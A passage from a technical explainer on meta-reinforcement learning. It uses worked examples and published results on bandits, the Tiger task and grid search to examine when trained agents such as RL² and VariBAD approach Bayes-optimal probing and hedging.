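The policy does not receive the goal, so the factors $\pi(a_k \mid h_k)$ are the same for every goal and cancel. This leaves Bayes' rule applied once per step. The training data therefore already contain the belief, as a proportion of trials.

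The average return after taking action $a$ in this history and acting optimally from then on is

$$Q(h_t, a) = \sum_g b_t(g)\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) \mid g, s_t, a\big],$$

where $V(h_{t+1})$ is the best expected return from the next history. This is the quantity that the Bayes-adaptive MDP maximizes at each step. A training algorithm can estimate it by averaging the returns that actually followed, without computing $b_t$.

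The robot at the hub illustrates this. Suppose a visit to the prize cell reveals the prize four times in five, and the robot starts 1,000 trials by visiting cell 1. The prize is there in 200 of them, and the robot finds it in 160. In the remaining 840 trials, the prize is in cell 1 in 40 and in each of the other cells in 200. As fractions of the 840, these are 1/21 and 5/21, the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. The training algorithm uses only the success rates in these trials, which are about 4% for a second visit to cell 1 and about 19% for a visit to cell 2. That difference is enough to train the robot to move on. If the robot had started with cell 1 in half as many trials, every count would be halved and the proportions would be the same.

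The cancellation fails if someone who knows the goal chooses the actions. A demonstrator who walks straight to cell 3 reveals that the prize is there, so a network trained on such demonstrations would learn to treat past actions as evidence. It might then treat its own guesses as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by letting the network choose the actions during training, even in a version where experts supply the correct answers.

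In that version, the loop is the same, but the network is trained to match the action an informed policy would take instead of to maximize reward. It does best by choosing each action with the probability that an informed agent would choose it, given the evidence so far. This is posterior sampling, so at the locking doors such a network would never read the sign. Sampling hidden goals is therefore enough to make a network adapt to evidence, but the network learns to seek evidence only if it is also trained to maximize reward.

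### What the premises leave open

The argument is about behavior, so it does not show that the network represents a belief. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent can act as if it held probabilities without computing any. For example, a robot that searches equally likely cells in numerical order only has to remember the last cell it visited, and it needs no memory if staying at the hub is optimal.

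Other problems require much more memory. Ortega and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of histories a network must treat differently grows exponentially with their length. Symmetries can greatly reduce this number. If the order of ten coin tosses doesn't matter, for example, a network has to distinguish only 11 possible counts of heads rather than 1,024 sequences. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) give direct evidence that memory matters. They trained agents on bandits and grid worlds with no reward for exploring. The agents still sought information, but this behavior disappeared when the researchers removed either the memory or the regularities that made past experience useful.

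Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the best policy "a very strong assumption". For predictors, the conditions for reaching the optimum are simple to state. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) uses the standard result that predicting the average outcome given the evidence minimizes mean squared error. A network approaches this prediction if it is flexible enough, training finds the global optimum, and the number of training tasks grows without limit. An agent faces an extra difficulty because its own policy determines what data it gets, so an agent that never reads the sign never learns how useful reading it is.

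Ortega and colleagues' recipe for agents therefore starts with random actions. The network estimates the future return of each action, and training moves each estimate toward the reward received plus the estimate at the next step. The program gradually shifts toward choosing the actions with the highest estimates, so the network has time to learn about the alternatives. This helps but doesn't guarantee optimal behavior. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found nearly optimal behavior on small problems. However, Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe how an agent that hasn't yet learned to use the results of probing can learn to avoid probing.

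Even a nearly maximal average return says little about rare situations. Suppose a policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and that some history $h$ occurs with probability $P_\pi(h)$ when the agent follows this policy. Without discounting, switching to the best possible behavior after $h$ would raise the expected return by $P_\pi(h)$ times the shortfall there. This gain can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so

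$$\text{shortfall after } h \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{P_\pi(h)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent could lose a full unit of reward in a situation that arises once in a hundred trials.

For histories that never occur in training, there is no limit. Suppose the prize was never in cell 5 during training, visits are reliable, and the robot has found cells 1 to 4 empty. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. The robot could take any action here and still have a perfect training score, even if going to cell 5 seems the obvious move. More generally, a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero however much evidence favors it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true situation is always among those sampled in training. When it isn't, the agent's behavior depends on how the network generalizes, which the argument does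 not cover.

### Which rewards count

A policy is Bayes-optimal only for a particular objective, and Norman and Clune distinguish two common ones. *Cumulative-reward* training, used in RL² and VariBAD, counts the reward from every episode with the current goal. *Final-episode-reward* training counts only the reward from the last episode, so the agent can explore in the earlier ones without being penalized for low reward.

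Suppose each move of the robot at the hub now subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.3, and visits are reliable. A full search takes five moves on average, for an expected return of −1, and a later trip to a known prize earns 0.6. Whether the robot should search depends on which episodes count:

| Episodes that count | Stay at the hub | Search fully, then return to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| One episode | 0 | −1.0 |
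| Both of two episodes | 0 | −0.4 |
| Only the second of two | 0 | 0.6 |
| All of three episodes | 0 | 0.2 |

When the objective counts the reward from both episodes, searching only some of the cells also has a negative expected return, so the best policy never leaves the hub. When it counts only the second episode, the best policy searches until the prize's location is certain. The search still lowers the first episode's reward by just as much, but that reward is not part of the objective. An efficient search and a wasteful one therefore score the same, as long as both finish in time.

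An agent also has no reason to hedge during free episodes. If an agent at the locking doors has one free episode and the reward stays in place for the next, it can walk through door A. Either result shows where the reward is, and both doors are available again in the next episode, so a step that would have been a commitment becomes a probe. This suits a simulator, where resets are easy, much better than a setting where the first mistake has lasting effects.

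Beck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the early episodes don't count toward performance, it may help to look through every drawer for the best utensils before cooking anything. If performance counts from the start, the cook might instead look for utensils while a pot of water boils, and accept worse ones.

A simple change to RL² turns one objective into the other. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced E-RL², a variant that sets the rewards from exploratory episodes to zero when calculating the weight update. The network still receives those rewards as inputs, so it can use them to learn about the current goal.

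Developers of language-model agents now face the same choice. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a model trained for the highest cumulative reward on games such as Minesweeper, then tested on unfamiliar ones. The search agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) is also trained on reward from all episodes by default, with an option to leave exploratory ones out. One reason to leave them out is that training for cumulative reward can get stuck on greedy behavior, a problem that *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) raises. Leaving them out may help training, but if the early rewards matter, an agent trained to ignore them is optimal for a different problem from the one it faces.

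### When it is optimal not to find out

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) state in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* that exploration is useful only because an agent meets similar states again, and that a greedy policy is optimal otherwise. In the example of the sign at the doors, exploration can be useful even if the agent gets only one attempt at the goal, because it faces the choice of door again after reading the sign. But the information must be able to improve a later decision, and enough reward must depend on that decision.

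Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out how much is enough in a two-armed bandit. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payoff $\mu$, drawn for each new bandit from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual payoffs vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. An agent with $T$ pulls that tests the uncertain arm $n$ times, then keeps whichever arm looks better, has an expected return of

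$$-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T - n)\, \mu\, P(\hat{\mu} > 0)\big],$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the tests and the probability is for a given $\mu$. Each test loses 1 on average, and the agent recovers the loss only if the arm turns out to be good and enough pulls remain.

In the simplest case $\sigma_l$ is zero, so one test reveals $\mu$ exactly. The formula then becomes $-1 + (T-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu, 0)]$. With $\sigma_p = 2$, a test is worthwhile if the agent has at least 4 pulls. With $\sigma_p = 1$ it needs 14, and with $\sigma_p = 0.5$ it needs 237. Noisy payoffs raise these numbers because the agent needs several tests to learn the same thing.

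Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. As the formula predicts, some networks learned to test the uncertain arm and others always chose the safe one, and longer lifetimes shifted the boundary between these behaviors in favor of testing. In the networks that always chose the safe arm, internal activity also stopped depending on which arm was better. Near the boundary, however, some networks never tested the uncertain arm even though testing was optimal.

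The researchers found the same pattern in a maze with a small reward in a fixed place and larger rewards in places that varied. Agents trained with short lifetimes repeatedly went to the small reward, while those with longer lifetimes searched for the larger ones. Some of the searching agents switched back to the small reward near the end, when they no longer had time to reach the larger one they had found.

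Strong discounting has a similar effect, since it shrinks the later gains that would justify a probe. The caterpillar on the weed should check the bush when the discount factor is 0.95. When it is 0.8, checking is worth about 100 and staying is worth 105, so the caterpillar should never check. An agent that does not investigate may therefore have learned its objective perfectly.

### Neutral to risk and ambiguity

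A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its average return, regardless of how widely its returns vary. On the line with two goals, for example, arrival times vary less from the middle, but under a fixed penalty per step this gives the agent no reason to go there. Standard meta-training therefore does not favor what people often mean by hedging, which is giving up some average return for safety.

Grau-Moya and colleagues call this indifference *risk-neutrality* and distinguish it from *ambiguity-neutrality*. Risk concerns outcomes with known probabilities, as in roulette, while ambiguity means the probabilities are unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent treats both alike, because it acts on its prior whether that prior reflects good data or a designer's guess. The researchers changed meta-training in two ways to produce agents that respond to risk or to ambiguity.

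To make agents sensitive to risk, they made the agent's luck depend on its own estimates. If $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the normal probability of the next state and $\hat{V}(s')$ the agent's current estimate of that state's value, the training program draws the next state with probability proportional to

$$T(s' \mid s, a)\, e^{\beta \hat{V}(s')}.$$

A negative $\beta$ makes outcomes that the agent values highly rarer than they should be, and a positive $\beta$ makes them more common. For small $\beta$, the value the agent learns for an action is approximately its normal average plus $\beta$ times the variance. The agent still maximizes its average return, but with the outcome probabilities shifted for or against it.

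They tested this with urns of ten marbles, in which green is worth 1, red −1 and white 0. If an urn has six green marbles and four red, $\beta = -1$ reduces the share of green draws from 60% to about 17%. After training, the agents chose between an all-white urn and each possible mixture of the three colors. With $\beta = -1$, the agents mostly took the white urn, even when the mixture had the higher average reward. They chose the mixture more often as $\beta$ increased, especially when its rewards varied widely. With $\beta = 0$, which is ordinary meta-training, the agents were nearly risk-neutral. The researchers suggest that noisy weight updates or a known tendency of such algorithms to overestimate values may explain why the agents weren't exactly risk-neutral.

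In another version, the urns' contents were hidden and each agent had 20 draws. All marbles in one urn were the same color, so a single draw revealed its contents. Agents trained with $\beta$ at or below zero always drew from that urn first, so risk aversion did not stop them from using one of their 20 draws to gain information.

To handle ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues needed a signal that a situation was unfamiliar. They trained 20 agents separately on urns with red, green and white marbles. The agents' value estimates agreed for familiar urns but diverged when an urn contained a new color. Another network, the top policy, then learned to choose using only the mean and spread of those estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never seen, with a payoff the researchers set.

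The test used yellow marbles, which were new to the top policy as well. The more yellow marbles an urn contained, the more the 20 agents disagreed. The top policy also avoided the urn more often if blue marbles had been worth −1 in training, and chose it more often if they had been worth a positive amount. In a grid world, agents that had good experiences with blue marbles collected more unfamiliar gray marbles than agents that had bad experiences. The more cautious agents also collected slightly fewer of the green marbles known to be good, because they steered around the gray ones.

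## How close trained agents come where the best policy can be computed

For a few small problems, researchers can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy and compare a trained agent with it. If the agent falls short, either training stopped before reaching the optimum or the network could not store the information the best policy needs. Matching the optimum is evidence of probing or hedging only when the task rewards them, and some of the tasks with known solutions barely do.

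### Bandits and the Gittins index

In a bandit with independent arms, the agent has to choose between the arm with the best record and arms it knows less about. If rewards are discounted and the horizon is infinite, it is Bayes-optimal to pull the arm with the highest Gittins index, which is calculated for each arm from that arm's record alone. An arm's index is the fixed reward per step at which taking that reward forever is worth the same as pulling the arm now and switching to the fixed reward whenever that looks better.

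For example, suppose an arm pays 1 or 0, and its payoff probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first pull pays 0.5 on average, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the arm's index is about 0.70. The agent should therefore choose it over a well-tested arm that pays 0.65 on average, because the new arm may turn out to be much better, and if it doesn't, the agent can switch back.

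Duan and colleagues trained RL² on bandits of this kind and averaged its total reward over 1,000 new ones. Three of their nine settings show the pattern:

| Problem | Random arm | Best record so far | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

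On the smallest problem RL² did as well as the Gittins index, but so did an agent that simply pulled the arm with the best record. Ten pulls leave little time for exploration to pay off, so this result is hardly evidence of probing. The largest problem is a better test. There, always following the best record earned about 61 less than the Gittins index, and RL² made up about 36 of that. (RL² could slightly outscore the index at 100 pulls because the index is not exactly optimal for a fixed number of pulls, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it.)

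To find out what held RL² back on the largest problem, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins agent. The imitating network did as well as the Gittins agent on new bandits. So the network could represent a near-optimal policy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. RL² dates from 2016, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what current methods would achieve.

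Longer horizons also made training harder on random MDPs with ten states and five actions, where both rewards and dynamics were hidden. Nobody can compute the optimum for these, so the comparison is with posterior sampling. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a total reward of 156 and posterior sampling earned 138. Over 100 episodes, RL² was slightly behind, with 1,914 against 1,940.

Wang and colleagues got a similar ranking on their two-armed bandits with 100 pulls. Their network did better than Thompson sampling and worse than the Gittins index. That result averages the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so a typical run may have done worse.

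### Comparing the agents' internal states

Mikulik and colleagues compared trained and optimal agents on 14 tasks, each 20 steps long. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next toss of a coin with unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task. The networks' predictions and returns ended up nearly indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and runs that differed early in training converged on the same behavior. Networks whose only memory was the last few steps did much worse.

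For the bandit tasks, the researchers compared returns instead of actions, because equally good policies can choose different actions. But an agent can make bad choices in rare situations and still earn a near-optimal return.

They also asked whether the trained networks work in the same way as the optimal agent. They treated both as *state machines*, which move between internal states as inputs arrive and produce outputs. Machine A *simulates* machine B if a fixed rule translates B's states into A's so that, when both receive the same inputs, their states keep matching and they give the same outputs.

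Suppose one machine stores the full sequence of coin tosses and another stores only the numbers of heads and tails. The counting machine can simulate the one that stores sequences, because each sequence has exactly one pair of counts. The reverse is impossible, because two heads and one tail could correspond to either heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other.

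The match can only be approximate with real networks, so Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate the states. They measured the mismatch in two ways. *State dissimilarity* is the average squared error between the translated states and the real ones. *Output dissimilarity* is how much the predictions or rewards change when a machine works from translated states.

The optimal agent simulated the trained ones almost perfectly, but the trained agents did not always simulate the optimal one. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep unnecessary details, such as the order of events, because training doesn't reward forgetting them. The method may also add to the mismatch, because the researchers translated an optimal state into a network state by setting only the few most important dimensions of the network's memory and filling the rest with averages. In the bandit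 tasks, the network's memory has 512 numbers, compared with at most four for the optimal agent.

State dissimilarity was a weak test by itself, because untrained networks often scored as well on it as trained ones. A random recurrent network tends to enter a different memory state after each history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts even though the network does nothing useful with them. Reading a belief from an agent's memory is therefore not evidence that the agent learned to compute it or that its actions depend on it.

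The experiment is strong evidence that training can find near-optimal behavior, but only on short problems with two arms. In these problems, pulling an arm to test it also earns reward, and the agent can always switch to the other arm, so it has nothing to hedge against.

Transformers can also score well even when irrelevant details of the evidence affect their choices. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that learn to predict the best arm from a record of pulls and rewards. In theory, this training produces posterior sampling, so two records with the same summary statistics should lead to the same choice probabilities. But when the researchers altered records without changing those statistics, the probabilities shifted systematically, even when the transformers performed about as well as Thompson sampling. Designing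 the networks to ignore the order of events did not remove the discrepancy.

### Tasks in which information has a price

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to a wider range of tasks, including some in which the agent must give up reward to learn anything. It compared RL² with an agent whose memory learns by predicting the next observation and reward, a method modeled on VariBAD. In this second agent, the usual reward-based training adjusts only the small network that chooses actions. In both agents, the memory feeds into a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers, called the bottleneck, and the actions depend on this layer.

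The predictive agent came close to the optimal return on every task. RL² missed it on two:

| Task | RL² compared with the optimum | Opportunity to probe | Opportunity to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Close | Trying the less familiar arm | None |
| Changing bandits | Close | Rechecking an arm | None |
| Tiger | Close | Listening | None |
| Moving tiger | Close at accuracy 0.8, short at 0.7 | Listening | None |
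| Oracle bandit | Short | Pulling the oracle arm | None |
| Hidden-goal cart | Close | Leaving the middle | Staying near the middle |

In the changing bandits, each arm switches at random between a higher and a lower payoff probability. RL² came close to the optimum on one version, which is good evidence that it can learn to probe. In that version, each arm's payoff probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. The first arm switches in 10% of steps, while the second is equally likely to be in either state at every step, so its expected payoff is always 0.5. If the first arm seems to have turned bad, its expected payoff falls below 0.5 and then drifts back toward 0.5 without ever passing it. An agent that compared only expected payoffs would never return to it. To benefit when the first arm turns good again, the agent has to recheck it at a small expected loss.

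#### The Tiger task

The Tiger task resembles the locking doors with an unreliable sign. Opening the door that hides a treasure adds 10 to the reward, and opening the one that hides a tiger subtracts 100. Listening subtracts 1 and identifies the tiger's door with an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.7. Listening is a probe, like reading the sign, and not a hedge.

Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the treasure is behind it with probability above 10/11, or about 0.91. To reach that level, the sounds favoring one door must outnumber the others by two at an accuracy of 0.8 and by three at 0.7. RL² came close to the optimal return in both cases.

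RL² fell short on the moving version, in which the tiger stays put with probability 0.9 at each step and changes doors with probability 0.1. (One caption in the paper swaps these two numbers.) Because the tiger can move, sounds become less informative as they age. At an accuracy of 0.7, it takes five agreeing sounds in a row to raise the probability that the tiger is behind the indicated door above 0.91, and more sounds can't raise it above about 0.92. If the tiger can move once more before the door opens, the maximum is 0.84, so opening a door never has a positive expected reward.

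The researchers then tested the agents on the moving task at an accuracy of 0.8, after training them only at 0.7. The predictive agent scored −15.9, close to the optimum, and RL² scored −25.6. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, an agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would score about −16 over 30 steps or −17 over 40. RL² apparently opened doors on too little evidence. It also hadn't mastered the task it trained on, so its poor transfer is not surprising. The predictive agent avoided opening doors too early, but its score doesn't show that it used the extra accuracy well, since constant listening would score about the same.

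#### The oracle bandit

The oracle bandit has 11 arms and lasts six pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh, the oracle arm, pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payoff of 0.3 means arm 3 is the winner. The oracle arm pays only 0.55 on average, while a random pull among the first ten averages 1.4. An agent that knew the winning arm would never pull the oracle arm, so this is the clearest test of probing in the set.

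Ignoring discounting, the best policy pulls the oracle once and the winning arm five times, and earns 25.55 on average. Searching the ten arms one by one without the oracle earns 14.4. An agent that pulled the oracle and then searched as if it had learned nothing would earn 11.55.

RL² learned to probe by pulling the oracle arm at the start, but it did not consistently use the answer to choose the right arm. This behavior can be stable because an agent that uses the answer in just over a fifth of episodes earns more than one that never pulls the oracle arm.

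In 2016, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a nearly identical task, and it did learn the optimal strategy. Their network received the previous reward through a separate input for each possible value. Kuo and colleagues' network received it as a single number, so it had to learn that 0.3 and 0.4 require entirely different actions. The input format probably explains much of the difference in results, although the two experiments also used different kinds of recurrent network.

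#### The hidden-goal cart

The cart moves along a track with a hidden goal at −1 or +1. At each of 30 steps, its reward is minus its distance from the goal, plus random noise. In the middle of the track, both possible goals are equally far away, so the reward gives no information about which is correct. The reward gives more information as the cart moves toward either end.

If the cart's speed is limited, the agent also has a reason to stay near the middle. Suppose the cart can move at most 0.25 per step and the agent finds out where the goal is while the cart is in the middle. The cart's distances from the goal after each move are then 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, for a total loss of 1.5. If the cart is at +0.5 when the agent finds out, the loss is 0.25 when the goal is +1 and 3.75 when it is −1, for an average of 2. The best policy has to balance hedging in the middle against moving outward for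 information.

Both agents came close to the best return, but an agent that picked a side at random and turned round when that side proved wrong might also do well. Kuo and colleagues report returns and internal states, not how long the carts stayed near the middle. The result is evidence that RL² can infer a hidden goal and act on it, but it does not show whether the agent hedges.

### What prediction adds

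The predictive agents' internal states were also closer to the optimal belief than RL²'s, including on tasks where both agents earned near-optimal returns. On the two-armed bandit, the error in translating optimal states into bottleneck states was 0.008 for the predictive agent and 0.054 for RL². On the oracle bandit, the errors were 0.02 and 0.51. RL² had a bottleneck of the same size, so limiting the number of dimensions was not enough to produce a compact belief. The predictive agent's recurrent memory still contained much more than the belief, with a corresponding error of 0.39 on the oracle bandit.

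Training a network to predict outcomes can teach it to store evidence before it has learned how to act on it. After the oracle arm returns 0.3, the network can predict arm 3's reward only if it has stored that number. Reward-based training reinforces remembering the number only when the network's later choices use it.

Kuo and colleagues removed parts of the predictive design to see which ones mattered. One part is a penalty that keeps each new belief close to the previous one unless the evidence justifies a change. Without it, agents matched the optimal agent less closely on most tasks. On the oracle bandit, output dissimilarity in one direction rose from about 0.03 to 0.59. But on the changing bandits, removing the penalty slightly improved the match between states.

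Another variant trained the memory on the reward signal as well as on prediction. This brought no consistent improvement, and Kuo and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to learning to predict. The bottleneck also had to be large enough. On the oracle bandit, two numbers were too few, but using as many as 32 did no harm.

The predictive agents also learned significantly faster than RL² when training switched to new goals. The researchers first trained both kinds of agent on oracle bandits in which only arms 1 to 5 could win, then continued training with arms 6 to 10 as the possible winners.

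*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared several ways of encoding an explicit belief, using the same learning algorithm and policy network for each. The encodings that reproduced the belief most accurately were not necessarily the best for choosing actions. Training an encoder in advance for a specific task often helped a great deal, but it did harm when it removed uncertainty that the agent needed to gather information.

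### Exact tests of newer agents

Two policies can earn almost the same return and still differ in when they stop gathering evidence. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tests for such differences. A transformer agent has to name a hidden target and can first pay for tools that return noisy evidence about it. The odds, prices, budgets and tool accuracies change from episode to episode, so a fixed routine can't do well, but the best policy can still be computed. Before testing the agent, the researchers search for a fixed set of histories in which several known strategies would act differently. They then check which strategy the agent's choices resemble most.

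Transformers trained on the final outcome learned different policies from those trained with rewards for intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues prove that intermediate rewards are safe only if every action that is best under them is also best for the final outcome. When they changed the intermediate rewards to come closer to meeting this condition, the transformers' decisions shifted accordingly.

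Language models can go wrong both in forming a belief and in acting on it. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) used a separate program to form the belief on the Tiger task. The program calculated the exact probability of each tiger position and gave the model those probabilities instead of the record of sounds. The model then earned more and acted more consistently.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether three models that work with images and text probe before committing. In one task, the model lifts cups one at a time to find a hidden object, and before each action it writes down which cups could still hide it. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had just listed several possible answers, the untrained models committed to an answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

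Sin and colleagues then trained the models with a reward for each action, based on the exact probabilities given the evidence so far. Premature commitment of this kind fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The share of episodes in which the model answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on the first benchmark, from 0.4% to 12% on the second, and from 36% to 74% on the third. The models had learned better when to commit, but at any given level of evidence their answers were no more accurate than before, and each evidence-gathering step was only about as informative.

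The researchers argue that a reward for the final answer cannot teach a model when to commit, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. That is true within a single episode, but over many episodes a guess between two cups is right half the time, while an answer backed by sufficient evidence should nearly always be right. The average return therefore favors gathering evidence unless the penalty for delay is large. The models trained on final answers still became less accurate on average than the untrained ones. A more likely explanation is that training failed to find the better policy, as it did on the largest bandits a decade earlier.

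## Agents that search for a hidden goal in space

When the hidden goal is a place, an agent must decide what to check and how to get there at the same time. Whether a cell is worth visiting next depends on which other cells are still unchecked, how far away they are and how many steps remain. An exact solution soon becomes infeasible to compute as the problem grows, but a plot of the agent's path shows which possible goals it checked and in what order. VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, also lets researchers plot the agent's approximate belief beside the path.

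### How VariBAD forms a belief

An exact belief requires a list of the possible goals and the probability of every observation under each of them. VariBAD learns a substitute for both. It describes a task by a short vector of numbers $m$, the task code, which acquires its meaning during training. Three neural networks use this code:

1. The *encoder* is a recurrent network that reads the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, which together define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution $q_t(m)$. This is the approximate belief after $t$ steps.
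2. The *decoder* receives a code drawn from $q_t$ and predicts the rewards and state changes of the entire trial, including the steps after $t$.
3. The *policy* receives the current state along with the means and variances, and chooses an action.

Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p}\left[J + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H^+} \mathrm{ELBO}_t\right], \qquad \mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q_t}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big).$$

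Here $J$ is the expected return, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $\tau$ is the record of states and rewards for the whole trial. The decoder gives this record the probability $p_\theta(\tau \mid m)$, so the first part of $\mathrm{ELBO}_t$ is high when codes drawn at step $t$ predict the trial well. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second part penalizes large changes in the belief from one step to the next. (ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", a quantity that is easier to calculate than the probability of the data and never exceeds its logarithm.)

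The penalty affects the quality of the belief. When Zintgraf and colleagues instead pulled every $q_t$ toward one fixed distribution, the variance rose after the agent found the goal, when it should have fallen to zero. Without any penalty, the variance collapsed because the encoder gave each history its own precise code.

In most of their experiments, reward trains only the policy, while prediction trains the encoder and decoder. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* argues for this separation because reward-based updates are noisy and would tie the code to whatever the current policy does. The agent no longer needs the decoder after training, but a design without the decoder and its objective would essentially be RL².

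### Why the decoder has to predict the future

Suppose 21 cells could hold the goal and the agent has found five of them empty. A decoder that only had to reproduce the past could predict no reward in any cell and never be wrong. If it also has to predict the rest of the trial, that prediction can fail, because the agent will visit some of the other 16 cells and may find the goal in one of them. The goal's location is still unknown, so the decoder does best by giving every unvisited cell some probability of reward. To do this, it needs a code that distinguishes the unvisited cells from those the agent has found empty.

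Zintgraf and colleagues tested this by changing what the decoder had to predict. When it was trained to predict only the past or only the next step, agents earned less reward, and the decoder predicted little or no reward anywhere until the agent had found the goal. When it was trained to predict only the future, agents did well, but the decoder also predicted rewards in some cells the agent had already found empty. The agent rarely returned to those cells, so training hardly corrected the error. Training the decoder to predict both past and future removed this error.

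The resulting predictions were still slightly too high for unvisited cells, perhaps partly because the goal is overrepresented in the training data from the later steps of a trial. An agent that finds the goal stays there and collects the reward repeatedly, but it passes through empty cells only briefly.

### Searching a grid

The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5×5 grid. The goal is equally likely to be in any cell except those around the start. Each step on the goal adds 1 to the return and each step anywhere else subtracts 0.1. After 15 steps the agent goes back to the corner, while the goal stays in place. Training counts the reward from four such episodes, or 60 steps. (The original paper by Zintgraf and colleagues misprints this total as 45, and their 2021 journal version corrects it.)

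Averaged over 20 training runs, VariBAD matched the informed policy from about the third episode, between the Bayes-optimal agent's second and posterior sampling's sixth.

The geometry of the grid allows an agent, after a single episode, to do as well as if it knew where the goal was. Suppose the excluded cells are the start and its three neighbors, which leaves 21 candidates. The first move always lands on an excluded cell, so the agent can check at most 14 candidates in the first episode, leaving at least 7. A walk along two edges of the grid to the opposite corner takes 8 moves and passes exactly 7 candidates. The agent can therefore check the other 14 first and leave these 7 for the second episode. The walk is a shortest route to each of them, so the agent will lose no time searching in that episode.

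With this plan, the expected return is 4.0 in the first episode and about 11.1 in each later one. An informed agent averages 11.1 in every episode.

Zintgraf and colleagues inspected individual runs and found that VariBAD learned an exactly Bayes-optimal policy in 4 of the 20. RL² did so in none, although its average return was also very close to the optimum. In the other runs, the cells left to search in the second episode did not all lie on one shortest route.

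The return gives the agent only a weak incentive to plan the second episode properly. Each extra step before reaching the goal lowers the return by 1.1, because the agent gets −0.1 instead of 1. If one leftover cell takes eight extra steps to reach, the agent loses 8.8 only when the goal is in that cell, so the expected loss is 8.8/21, or about 0.4. The best total over four episodes is about 37, so a policy that plans the second episode poorly can still come within about 1% of the optimum.

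VariBAD was also more stable than RL² when both agents ran for two episodes longer than in training, without their memory being cleared. RL²'s return fell after the fourth episode, probably because its 128-number memory drifted, while VariBAD's belief stayed concentrated on the goal.

### Greedy search and planned search

An agent can perform well on the grid without considering the value of future evidence. The certainty-equivalent agent ignores that value but still searches quite efficiently. It goes to the nearest unvisited cell, because an unvisited cell has a higher expected reward than one it has found empty. If it finds nothing, it updates its belief and moves on to the next. However, it would never accept a penalty to read a sign.

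This happens because every step of the search also leads toward a possible goal. An informed agent would take the same step if the goal were in the next cell, so no single step shows that the agent is probing. Evidence of planning comes from the order in which the agent visits cells, especially which ones it leaves for later. By that standard, the agent planned the whole search in 4 of VariBAD's 20 runs. In the other 16, it searched well but may or may not have planned.

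The grid provides even less evidence about hedging. No move makes a goal permanently unreachable, and the agent gets no information by waiting. Ending an episode near the center doesn't help the agent either, because the next episode always starts in the corner.

### Simulated robots

Zintgraf and colleagues also trained VariBAD on simulated bodies that had to run in a hidden direction or at a hidden speed, reach a hidden position, or walk with unknown physical properties. VariBAD and RL², both trained for the highest return over two episodes, were the only methods that adapted within the first episode. VariBAD earned more than RL² on five of the six tasks and about the same on the sixth. PEARL, a 2019 method that works much like posterior sampling, did well only from the third episode. It acted on one guess per episode, so in one example where the body had to run left, it could run right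 for a whole episode before changing its guess.

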